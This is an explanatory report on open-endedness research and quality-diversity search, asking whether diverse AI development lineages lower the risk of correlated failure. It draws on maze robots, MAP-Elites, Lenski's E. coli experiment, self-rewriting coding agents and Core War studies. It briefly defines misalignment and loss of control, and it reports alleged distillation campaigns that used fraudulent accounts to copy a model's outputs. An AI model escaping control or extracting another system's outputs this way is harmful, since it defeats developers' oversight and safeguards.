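# Open-endedness research and the case for keeping AI development trajectories diverse

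## What is open-endedness, and what would it mean to keep AI development diverse?

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can still learn from. The usual example is biological evolution, which still produces new kinds of organism after some four billion years. Human science and technology are another example. Computer scientists try to work out what such processes have in common and to write software that is also open-ended. Some of their programs do better when they keep many different lines of descent, an approach called quality-diversity search, than when they keep only the best line so far. That finding may bear on whether the world is safer with many distinct lines of AI systems or with few.

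### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. The paper gives the example of a student who reads everything a research laboratory has published up to a certain date and then tries to predict what its later papers will contain. The papers are novel if every future paper is followed by one that would surprise this student even more. For example, someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, and quantum mechanics harder. The papers are learnable if reading more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict.

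The formal version needs one quantity. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the size of the observer's error when, having seen the first $t$ products, they try to predict product number $T$. Novelty is then the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that if the student stops reading at any date, there is always a paper further on that they would predict worse. Learnability is the condition

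$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that for any given future paper, more reading beforehand reduces the error.

A process can easily meet only one of the two conditions. A television showing random static is learnable, but it offers nothing new once the viewer understands that it is static. If someone keeps switching the set to new, unrelated kinds of noise, the viewer keeps being surprised, but the process isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

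Under this definition, open-endedness depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student and meaningless to a mouse. An open-ended process also need not produce good things or explore every possibility. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition and points out that the discoveries could include the recipe for a dangerous new virus. Hughes and colleagues mention programs that play the board game Go far better than any human yet lose to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn, a weakness that remained even as training kept producing new and stronger play.

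The idea came from artificial life, a field whose researchers study life by building lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams et al., 2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work by Lindgren in 1991 and Tom Ray in 1996. Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small computer programs copy themselves and mutate. Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms at first and then petered out. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish ran Tierra for six billion instructions and found that its organisms grew from 80 to 526 instructions long without becoming any more complex by his measure. Explaining why the Earth's biosphere did not stall in the same way became one of the field's central problems. Later researchers noticed that processes other than evolution can also be open-ended, and *An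 Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau et al., 2019) widened the subject to open-endedness "in any form", including human invention. One study it reviews found new clusters of industries continually appearing in patent records.

Open-endedness has no settled definition. Some older accounts require an indefinite increase in complexity, others a continuing supply of new adaptations, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) holds that the field still lacks a rigorous definition. The observer-based definition has the advantage of applying to a laboratory or an industry as readily as to a population of organisms.

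### Lineages, monocultures and catastrophe

A lineage, in what follows, is a line of AI systems in which developers build each one from its predecessors' weights, data, outputs or methods. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output.)

Descent is easiest to see when weights pass from one model to the next. Developers usually train a large general model once, at great expense (pre-training). They or others then adapt it by training it a little further on additional data (fine-tuning). *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the result as a tree in which the pre-trained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights it started from.

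Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such family trees among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Granite 3.1, IBM's language model, had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were quantizations, copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Developers also merge models, so a model can have more than one parent, unlike in a formal tree.

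Laufer and colleagues compared models' descriptions and documentation and found that models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. Oddly, two siblings resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. They attribute this to developers who start from the same model tending to make similar changes, such as dropping support for languages other than English. So a lineage can branch many times and still produce similar models.

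Behaviour can also pass between models without any transfer of weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions, but they can also distil a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, extends the charge to six Chinese companies and to models from other American developers. The accusers are a commercial rival and a rival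 government, so the details should be treated with some caution. If the charge is even roughly right, some Chinese and American models belong partly to the same lineages.

The words monoculture and polyculture come from farming. One pest can destroy a farmer's whole harvest if he plants a single crop, but probably only part of it if he plants several. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) apply the terms to decisions such as hiring, where monoculture means that every firm uses the same algorithm and polyculture means that different firms use different ones. They warn against judging monoculture by "a quick analogy with agriculture", and they find it less harmful than its critics suppose. In this report, a monoculture is a population of identical or nearly identical AI systems, and a polyculture is a population of AI systems that differ. The worry about monoculture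 is correlated failure, in which several systems fail on the same occasion or from the same cause more often than they would by chance.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Catastrophic risk is the chance of irreversible harm on a civilisational scale. One way such harm could happen is through loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Misalignment does not always lead to catastrophe, since a misaligned system may only flatter its users. A system that faithfully serves its user can also do enormous harm if the user wants a biological weapon.

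### The number of projects and the difference between systems

People who call for "diversity" in AI often mean that more companies or countries should have advanced systems of their own. Others mean that the systems should be less alike. Either kind of diversity can exist without the other.

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) finds that diversity in ecology, economics and energy policy is always some mix of three properties: variety (how many types there are), balance (how evenly the total is spread among them) and disparity (how different the types are from one another). In his example, a habitat with twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer than twenty species that include insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, twenty AI companies could add little diversity if they are all much alike.

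Diversity also depends on balance. Stirling argues that an energy supply with three very different sources, one of which provides 90%, may reasonably count as less diverse than an even split among three more similar sources. By the same reasoning, a dozen unusual AI models add little diversity if nearly everyone uses one other model.

Leaving balance aside, number and difference give four combinations.

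| | Systems nearly the same | Systems very different |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A company trains one model and serves copies of it to every customer | One laboratory evolves a population of unlike agents, as in POET |
| Many projects | Many developers release lightly altered versions of IBM's Granite | Rival laboratories use separate data and methods and copy nothing from each other |

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) trains a population of simulated agents, each paired with an environment that changes during training. This single project produces what Hughes and colleagues describe as a diverse population of specialists. A large AI company could in principle do something similar with its main products, though it would have to pay for several development programmes where one might be enough.

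The Granite case is the reverse, with many parties involved but one common ancestor. Rival companies that each train a model from scratch can still end up with similar systems if they gather the same web text, read the same research and copy whatever last worked for a competitor. All the advanced systems might then prove aligned or misaligned together, however many firms owned them. The bottom right-hand corner of the table is the hardest to illustrate with a real case. A hypothetical example would be one laboratory that trains on human writing, another whose agents learn only by playing against each other in simulated worlds, and a third that builds its systems from hand-written logical rules.

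The rows of this table show whether the world is unipolar, with one dominant AI project or power, or multipolar, with several of comparable strength. The columns show whether it is a monoculture or a polyculture. The distinction matters in practice because a policy can easily change one without changing the other. If a court split an AI company in two and gave each half a copy of the company's model, there would be one more project but no more diversity. A government that merged all its country's laboratories but ordered them to keep several different designs going would have fewer projects and might lose no diversity.

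### Diverse in what?

AI systems can differ in at least these respects:

- Their training data. Two models that learned from the same web pages may have picked up the same mistakes from them.
- The algorithm, which covers both the structure of the model and the procedure that trains it.
- Fine-tuning. A hospital and a bank can start from the same base model and adapt it to quite different work.
- Values, in the sense of what a system tries to bring about and what it refuses to do.
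- The developer, and with it the security practices, incentives and management behind the system.
- The country, which determines whose laws apply and which government can give the developer orders.

Developer and country are the easiest of these to count, but they are the least informative about how a system behaves. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege distillation campaigns, which would produce models that come from different developers and countries but were trained on the same outputs.

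This is why "diverse" means little without saying in what respect. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model in different ways. If the base model has a hidden flaw that fine-tuning does not remove, both products have it, and they are a monoculture with respect to that flaw. If one company's fine-tuning accidentally rewards the model for telling users what they want to hear, the other company's product may not have that problem, in which case the same two products are a polyculture with respect to it.

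The choice of categories has a similar effect. Stirling notes that "renewable energy" can be one entry in a list of power sources, or can itself count as a highly diverse mixture of wind, solar, tidal and other sources. "Large language model" can likewise count as one category or many. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that to say models agree too much, a researcher needs some idea of how much they ought to agree, which depends on the models and questions being compared. Many models may answer the same question wrongly because they share a defect, or because the question is hard.

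Diversity in values is a more awkward goal than diversity in data or algorithms, because adding a misaligned system to a population of well-aligned ones also makes that population more diverse. Diversity has more ordinary drawbacks too. Stirling observes that deliberate diversification means backing options that would otherwise rank lower, and that it often sacrifices standardisation, accountability and economies of scale. For AI, that could mean deploying a less well-tested safety method partly because it is different.

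Whether diversity is worth these drawbacks depends on how it affects the worst outcomes. A flaw that ruins one system might not affect others that differ in the relevant respect, and those systems might help people notice the failure and recover from it. But each additional lineage of AI systems could also go wrong, and if a single failure is enough to cause an irreversible disaster, the systems that still work would be of little help. Adding more lineages could raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, and so could making them more different from each other, but the two changes need not have the same effect.

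## Why does a search that keeps many lineages find what direct optimisation misses?

Most of the evidence that keeping many lineages can help comes from computer search. Suppose an engineer wants a robot that walks fast. She can write a program that generates random designs, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, called mutations, then scores the copies and repeats the process. Computer scientists call this an evolutionary algorithm. Usually the score measures how close a design comes to the goal, and the program drops designs that score badly. This is direct optimisation, and it works well as long as improving the score also brings the search closer to what the engineer wants.

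### Deception and stepping stones

Improving a score sometimes leads away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person has to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. A program that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject that move.

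Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. In a finger trap, for example, pushing the fingers inwards is a stepping stone, because it achieves little in itself but the escape depends on it.

If researchers knew the stepping stones beforehand, they could reward each one in turn. Some do this by training programs on a series of easier tasks, but that requires detailed knowledge of the problem, which may not exist for an ambitious goal. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which leaves the goal out of the score and rewards any behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced.

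One example is a simulated robot learning to walk on two legs. The first robots all fall over. A program that rewards distance may settle on robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is probably a dead end. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, even if the robot gets no further. Once the search has run out of new ways to fall immediately, a robot can only do something different by staying upright for a bit.

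To measure novelty, the program describes each behaviour $x$ by a few numbers, such as the place where the robot ended up. It then finds the $k$ most similar behaviours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, among the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries, and takes the average distance to them:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

A behaviour with a high enough $\rho$ goes into the archive. Without the archive, the search could return to behaviours it had already tried and treat them as new.

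### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with direct optimisation on simulated robots that had to drive through a maze in a limited time. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The search evolved these networks rather than specific routes through the maze.

The experiment used the same evolutionary algorithm with three different rewards. Goal-directed search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished. The third version, a control, assigned scores at random.

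The easier of the two mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. Goal-directed search and novelty search both solved it in all 40 runs, but goal-directed search needed 56,334 attempts on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. Random scoring solved it in 21 runs.

In the harder maze, a robot had to pass through places with much worse scores to reach the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, goal-directed search in 3, and random scoring in 4, so distance to the goal was no better a guide than chance in this maze. The goal-directed robots clustered in the dead ends, while the novelty-search robots' end points were spread over the whole maze. Novelty search also produced robots that walked significantly further in the walking task.

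A search can solve a maze without any reward for reaching the end. This works because an enclosed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish, and a robot that keeps driving into walls can't reach most of them. To finish somewhere new, it has to get better at driving through mazes.

Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the outer walls, so that robots could drive off into unlimited empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2 of 100. Robots could now easily finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes, whereas rewarding novelty had helped when reaching new places took some skill.

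### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not select for quality. Quality-diversity search does, but each solution competes only with others of the same kind. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail.

The user first chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which the solutions should differ. For robot designs, the performance might be speed and the features might be height and weight. The program divides each feature into ranges, which gives a grid, and each cell of the grid can hold one design. After putting some random designs into their cells, the program repeats four steps:

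1. Pick an occupied cell at random.
2. Copy the design in it and change the copy at random.
3. Test the copy to get its performance and its features. The features determine which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds a worse design. Otherwise discard it.

The designs in the grid are the archive.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. The grid has three heights and three weights, so there are nine cells. The program starts with a short, heavy robot of speed 5, a robot of medium height and medium weight with speed 2, and a tall, heavy robot of speed 1. The next four rounds go like this:

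- The program picks the short, heavy robot. The altered copy is also short and heavy but has speed 4, so the program discards it.
- It picks the medium robot. The copy is lighter and has speed 3. The cell for light robots of medium height is empty, so the copy goes in.
- It picks that copy. The new copy is tall and light, has speed 7, and goes into another empty cell.
- It picks the tall, light robot. The copy is tall and heavy and has speed 4, so it replaces the tall, heavy robot of speed 1.

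The archive now looks like this:

| | Short | Medium height | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | empty | 3 | 7 |
| Medium weight | empty | 2 | empty |
| Heavy | 5 | empty | 4 |

A program that kept only the fastest robot would have kept the one with speed 5 and discarded those with speeds 2 and 3. It could then have found the tall, light robot only by a lucky jump from the short, heavy one. The archive kept the two slow robots, and they served as stepping stones to the fastest.

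Researchers commonly judge an archive by two numbers, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, define. Coverage is the fraction of cells that hold a solution. The QD-score is the total performance of all the stored solutions:

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{c} f(x_c)$$

where $x_c$ is the solution in cell $c$ and $f$ is its performance. In the example, coverage rose from 3/9 to 5/9 and the QD-score from 8 to 21. Neither number shows how good the best solution is. An archive of nine robots with speed 3 would have full coverage and a QD-score of 27, although its fastest robot would be less than half as fast as the one in the table. Full coverage may also be impossible, since physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight.

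The fourth round of the example shows what Mouret and Clune call goal switching, in which a design from one cell produces a better design for another. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. The advantage comes from running many searches at once and also from using designs found in one search as starting points for others.

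Mouret and Clune also report that MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than ordinary optimisers do. But they describe their experiments as preliminary and say they will redo all of them, so the paper is better evidence for how the method works than for how large the gain is.

### The robot that learned to limp

An archive can also be useful after the search ends, if circumstances change and the best solution stops working. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) tested this with a real six-legged robot, and is the closest thing in this literature to an experiment on diversity as insurance.

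They used MAP-Elites on a simulation of the robot to build an archive of gaits. They measured performance by walking speed, and the features were the share of the time that each of the six legs touched the ground. Each leg had five levels, so the archive had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. The search filled about 13,000 of them, or roughly 83%, in 40 million simulated trials that took about two weeks on one computer.

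They then damaged the real robot. When its speed fell, the robot tried the stored gait with the highest predicted speed and measured the result with its camera. It revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones, then chose another to try. It stopped when a gait reached 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the archive. Nobody told the robot what was broken, and it had no procedure for working that out.

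The comparison was with a standard gait that engineers had designed by hand. These are the speeds, with medians for the gaits from the archive:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait from the archive (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
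| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With one or more damaged legs, the robot typically recovered in about a minute, after eight trials. The standard gait is a weak baseline because nobody designed it for a robot with a missing leg. A fairer baseline is a standard learning method that searched the 36 joint-control settings directly, without the archive, and it found no working gait.

When the robot lost a leg, most of the fast gaits in the archive failed together. The gaits that still worked included some that had hardly used that leg. The search had kept these because each was the best of its kind, even though other gaits were faster. Cully and colleagues hadn't included them to prepare for that injury.

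The archive was useful partly because a failed gait did little harm. The robot lost a few seconds and could then try another. If the first failure had destroyed the robot, the thousands of other gaits in its memory would have been useless.

### One population in twelve

The idea can also be tested in real organisms, where no designer chooses the features. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Researchers keep them in separate flasks, move 1% of each population to fresh food every day and freeze a sample every 500 generations.

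The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The flasks also contain about twelve times as much citrate, a standard ingredient that helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can't normally use citrate as food when oxygen is present, so this large food supply went unused.

The twelve populations mostly evolved alike. *What is adaptation by natural selection* reports that after 50,000 generations a typical population was about 70% fitter than its ancestor, and any two populations differed by only a few percent. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that populations in the same conditions usually evolve in broadly the same direction.

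Blount (2011) describes one exception in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*. In January 2003, a member of Lenski's laboratory noticed that one flask was cloudier than the rest. Contamination had caused every earlier case of this, so the laboratory threw the population away. It was the most interesting lineage in the experiment, and the laboratory could restart it only because it had frozen a sample at generation 33,000. The restarted population turned cloudy within three weeks, and tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate.

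Blount then went back through the frozen samples. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, he found no citrate users in the first 31,000 generations. They made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% about a thousand generations later, then nearly died out before a stronger version took over. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use citrate after more than 65,000 generations.

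Citrate use may have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. To find out which, Blount and his colleagues restarted the population thousands of times from 16 points in its history and let it evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, the starting point shouldn't have mattered. But citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations.

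So some earlier mutation, and probably more than one, had made citrate use much more likely. Natural selection couldn't have favoured these stepping stones for that effect, since citrate use didn't exist yet.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) complicated this account by examining how competition within the population had affected the new ability. As Blount and colleagues summarise the findings, weak citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even to the ancestor. In the early generations, however, mutants that were much better at using glucose were sweeping through the population, and a weak citrate user could not have competed with them. Some of those glucose mutations then made citrate use harmful for a time. By the time it became slightly useful again, competition over glucose had eased, and the weak citrate users survived long enough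 to improve. This looks a lot like deception, because selection for the quickest gains on glucose eliminated the bacteria that might have led to a much larger food supply.

In another replay, Woods and colleagues took four closely related clones from an early stage of one of the other populations. The clones represented two lineages, one of which later took over while the other died out. The lineage that took over had been less fit at that early stage, but it won because it was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. Keeping only the fitter bacteria at that stage would have eliminated it.

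Unlike the lineages in a MAP-Elites archive, the twelve populations of bacteria never exchanged anything, so the benefit of having twelve came from separate attempts at something unlikely. If each population had a one in twelve (about 8%) chance of evolving citrate use, there was about a 65% chance that at least one would. These figures are only illustrative, because one success is too little data to estimate the chance reliably.

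Separate lineages also lost some of their differences when they faced the same demands. In an experiment that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers moved bacteria from all twelve populations to another sugar, maltose, after 2,000 generations on glucose. Their fitness on maltose varied widely at first but became much more similar over another 1,000 generations.

### When direct optimisation is better

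A later experiment on citrate use favours direct optimisation. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected bacteria specifically for the ability to grow on citrate, and the ability evolved quickly. Blount and colleagues reply that this took prolonged and intense selection focused on that one trait. Both points seem right. Someone who already knows that citrate use is possible, and can reward it, doesn't need to wait 31,000 generations for it to evolve.

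Direct optimisation is the better choice when the score isn't deceptive. In a maze without dead ends, a robot that keeps getting closer to the exit will reach it, so there is no reason to send others into every corner. But it's hard to know beforehand whether a score is deceptive because, as Lehman and Stanley note, nobody can in general predict how a search will do on a problem without running it. Their rule of thumb is that more ambitious goals are more likely to be deceptive.

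Keeping many solutions also takes more trials. The 40 million trials for the six-legged robot were feasible because they ran in simulation. The grid grows very fast with the number of features. At five levels per feature, six features give 15,625 cells and ten give almost ten million. A program that uses its trials to fill those cells has fewer left for improving the best solution.

Another limit is that someone has to choose which differences count. Lehman and Stanley tried a version of novelty search that described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from it. This version solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Similarly, a grid that sorts robots by height and weight could have excellent coverage even if every robot in it had the same faulty motor.

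The choice of features used to compare behaviours doesn't have to be perfect. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, novelty search took about three times as many attempts but still worked. Cully and colleagues got similar results when they picked six features at random from a list of 63. But the researchers had written all 63 to describe a walking robot, so even the random choice drew on what they knew about walking.

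### Quality-diversity search with language models

These robot experiments are more than a decade old and used tiny neural networks. The networks that solved the hard maze had about 33 connections on average. By 2026 researchers were applying the same methods to language models with tens of billions of parameters, partly because a language model tends to give much the same answer each time it gets the same request.

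Guo and colleagues built a system that evolves about 32,000 numbers and feeds them into a language model ahead of each request to steer the answer. The model's weights stay fixed. Other methods have the language model itself write the altered copies. As MAP-Elites does with robots, the system sorts answers into cells by their features and keeps the best answer in each cell. For programming tasks, the features include the code's length and complexity and whether it uses loops or recursion. For creative writing, they include how positive and how formal the text is.

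In tests that included older open-weight models such as Llama-3-70B, coverage was 46.4% higher and the QD-score 41.4% higher than with an earlier quality-diversity method. Guo and colleagues chose the features that define coverage, so the practical results are more informative. Using the archive to generate software tests produced 34% more edge cases, the unusual inputs that programs often handle badly. Using it as fine-tuning data raised accuracy by 8.3%.

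All the answers in each archive came from a single model with fixed weights, so they could differ a great deal in length, style and method and still share whatever mistakes that model tends to make.

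## Does the lesson carry over from a search archive to AI development?

The archives in the experiments described so far held robot gaits or a language model's answers. Since 2025, researchers have also built archives of AI agents that write their own successors, and these archives are much closer to a lineage of AI systems.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that starts with a single coding agent, meaning a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The agent's tools and instructions are themselves code, so it can edit those too. The program repeats four steps:

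1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the logs of the parent's test and suggest an improvement.
3. Have the parent write that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy on programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive. Otherwise discard it.

The software around the underlying model evolves, while the model's weights stay fixed. For example, the first agent could only overwrite whole files, but a descendant gained a tool for replacing individual passages. Other descendants made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

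Unlike MAP-Elites, the program has no grid, and every working agent stays in the archive. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets $0.5\times 0.2=0.10$. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

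Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions. They used SWE-bench, a set of tasks that require changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. After 80 new agents, the best one in each version solved these shares of the tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
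| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, and any agent can be the parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the agents barely improved and scored 27 points lower on SWE-bench. Much of the archive's value was as a backup that let the program undo bad changes. Returning to the best agent each time recovered 16.7 of those points, and branching from weaker agents as well added the other 10.3. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 16 and 8 points. An AI developer can get most of this benefit by saving old versions of its own system, without developing a second lineage.

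The smaller part looks like the stepping stones in the earlier experiments. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but their later descendants outscored every agent before them. A program that always picked the top scorer would have passed over those two ancestors.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version only once, except for the full version on Polyglot, which they ran three times. It averaged 40.7% there, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 8-point gap is large relative to that spread, but the other version in the comparison was run only once.

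*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better statistics for a successor system, with five runs of each version. The agents in this system could also rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score was 0.710 with the archive and 0.0 without it. On another, designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, the scores were 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. The zero is less dramatic than it looks. The starting agent also scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and most of the runs without an archive apparently never fixed that.

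In both projects, as in the archives of language-model answers, everything depended on the same underlying models and shared their blind spots.

### Four models or four copies

Two studies of a programming game called Core War come closer to testing differences between models. In Core War, which dates from 1984, players write small programs called warriors. A simulator places them at random in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code, and the last warrior running wins. A process that executes an instruction called DAT stops, so one common attack is to scatter DATs around the memory and wait for the opponent to execute one. Other warriors copy themselves to many places, or search for the opponent's code before attacking.

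In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) had language models write and alter warriors, and used MAP-Elites to sort the results by how much of the memory a warrior touched and by the length of its code multiplied by how long it survived. They compared a single model working alone, a team of four copies of one model, and a team of four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). Each arrangement had about 250 model calls per round, so each team member had about a quarter as many as a model working alone.

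Each team member kept its own archive. After every round it sent its best warrior to the other three, which used it as an opponent and stored it if it filled an empty cell. At the end Donaghy and Rastogi merged each team's four archives, keeping the best warrior for each cell:

| Arrangement | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
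| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the work among different models increased coverage, but splitting it among copies of one model did not increase it at all. The warriors that team members exchanged may explain the difference. When GPT-5.2 worked with copies of itself, about 9% of the warriors it received filled an empty cell in its archive, compared with 45% in the mixed team.

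The mixed team's best warriors improved less than its coverage did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best warrior beat or tied 85% of a set of human-written opponents when the model worked in the mixed team, 82.5% when it worked with copies of itself and 77.5% when it worked alone. Those gaps are no larger than the variation between runs.

This is thin evidence for a general claim about model diversity. Donaghy and Rastogi average "all available runs" without saying how many there were, and they tested only one game. They give one coverage figure for all the models that worked alone, so readers can't tell how the best of the four would have done by itself. They also work for Gensyn, which develops the peer-to-peer network the models used to exchange warriors, and the result suits its business. The reported QD-scores also conflict. The table of final results puts the mixed team well ahead, but the caption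 to the graph of the same scores has the four copies in the lead through the final round. The mixed team has the best coverage in both accounts, so that result is safer to rely on.

The other study, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), examines what happens to separate lines over time. It used an earlier version of the search software that Donaghy and Rastogi later extended, with one model, GPT-4.1 mini, throughout. Each of the 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior, and in each round the program evolved a new warrior to beat the winners of earlier rounds.

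Diversity helped within a run. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, the search did worse. But across the 96 runs, the warriors behaved more and more alike as they improved.

Kumar and colleagues measured behaviour by scoring each warrior against 317 human-written opponents. Two warriors with the same list of scores lose to the same opponents, a small-scale version of correlated failure. Meanwhile, the warriors' code stayed as varied as before. If AI systems developed in the same way, an inspector comparing their designs would see many lineages, even though an attacker who could beat one system might be able to beat most of them.

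The effect was weak, though. It appeared only in the combined statistics for all the runs, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Since every run used the same language model, it's also unclear whether lines based on different models would converge.

In an earlier experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. For 96.3% of those opponents, at least one warrior in the collection could win or tie, while the average warrior could do so against only 27.9%. But a varied collection like this helps only if someone knows which warrior to send or can lose a few battles while finding out.

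### Would a team of different agents do better research?

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo argue that major intellectual breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent system. They draw mainly on research about how human groups solve problems.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue, in part, that a varied group searches more widely. Suppose one engineer improves a design by changing its shape and another by changing its materials. When no change of shape helps any more, the first engineer is stuck, but the second may still find a better material, which may make a different shape worth trying. Singer and Garzino Demo cite a theorem by Hong and Page that says a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem for this sort of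 reason.

They also argue that a varied group is slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters kept studying them, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were the cause. Finally, some members of a group can be cautious while others take risks, but one researcher would find it hard to do both. AI agents could have these advantages without the personal friction that makes disagreement difficult for people.

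The historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Singer and Garzino Demo chose them from among successes. Most dissenting lines of research fail, and a fair comparison would include the resources spent on them. The paper also doesn't report any experiments with AI agents.

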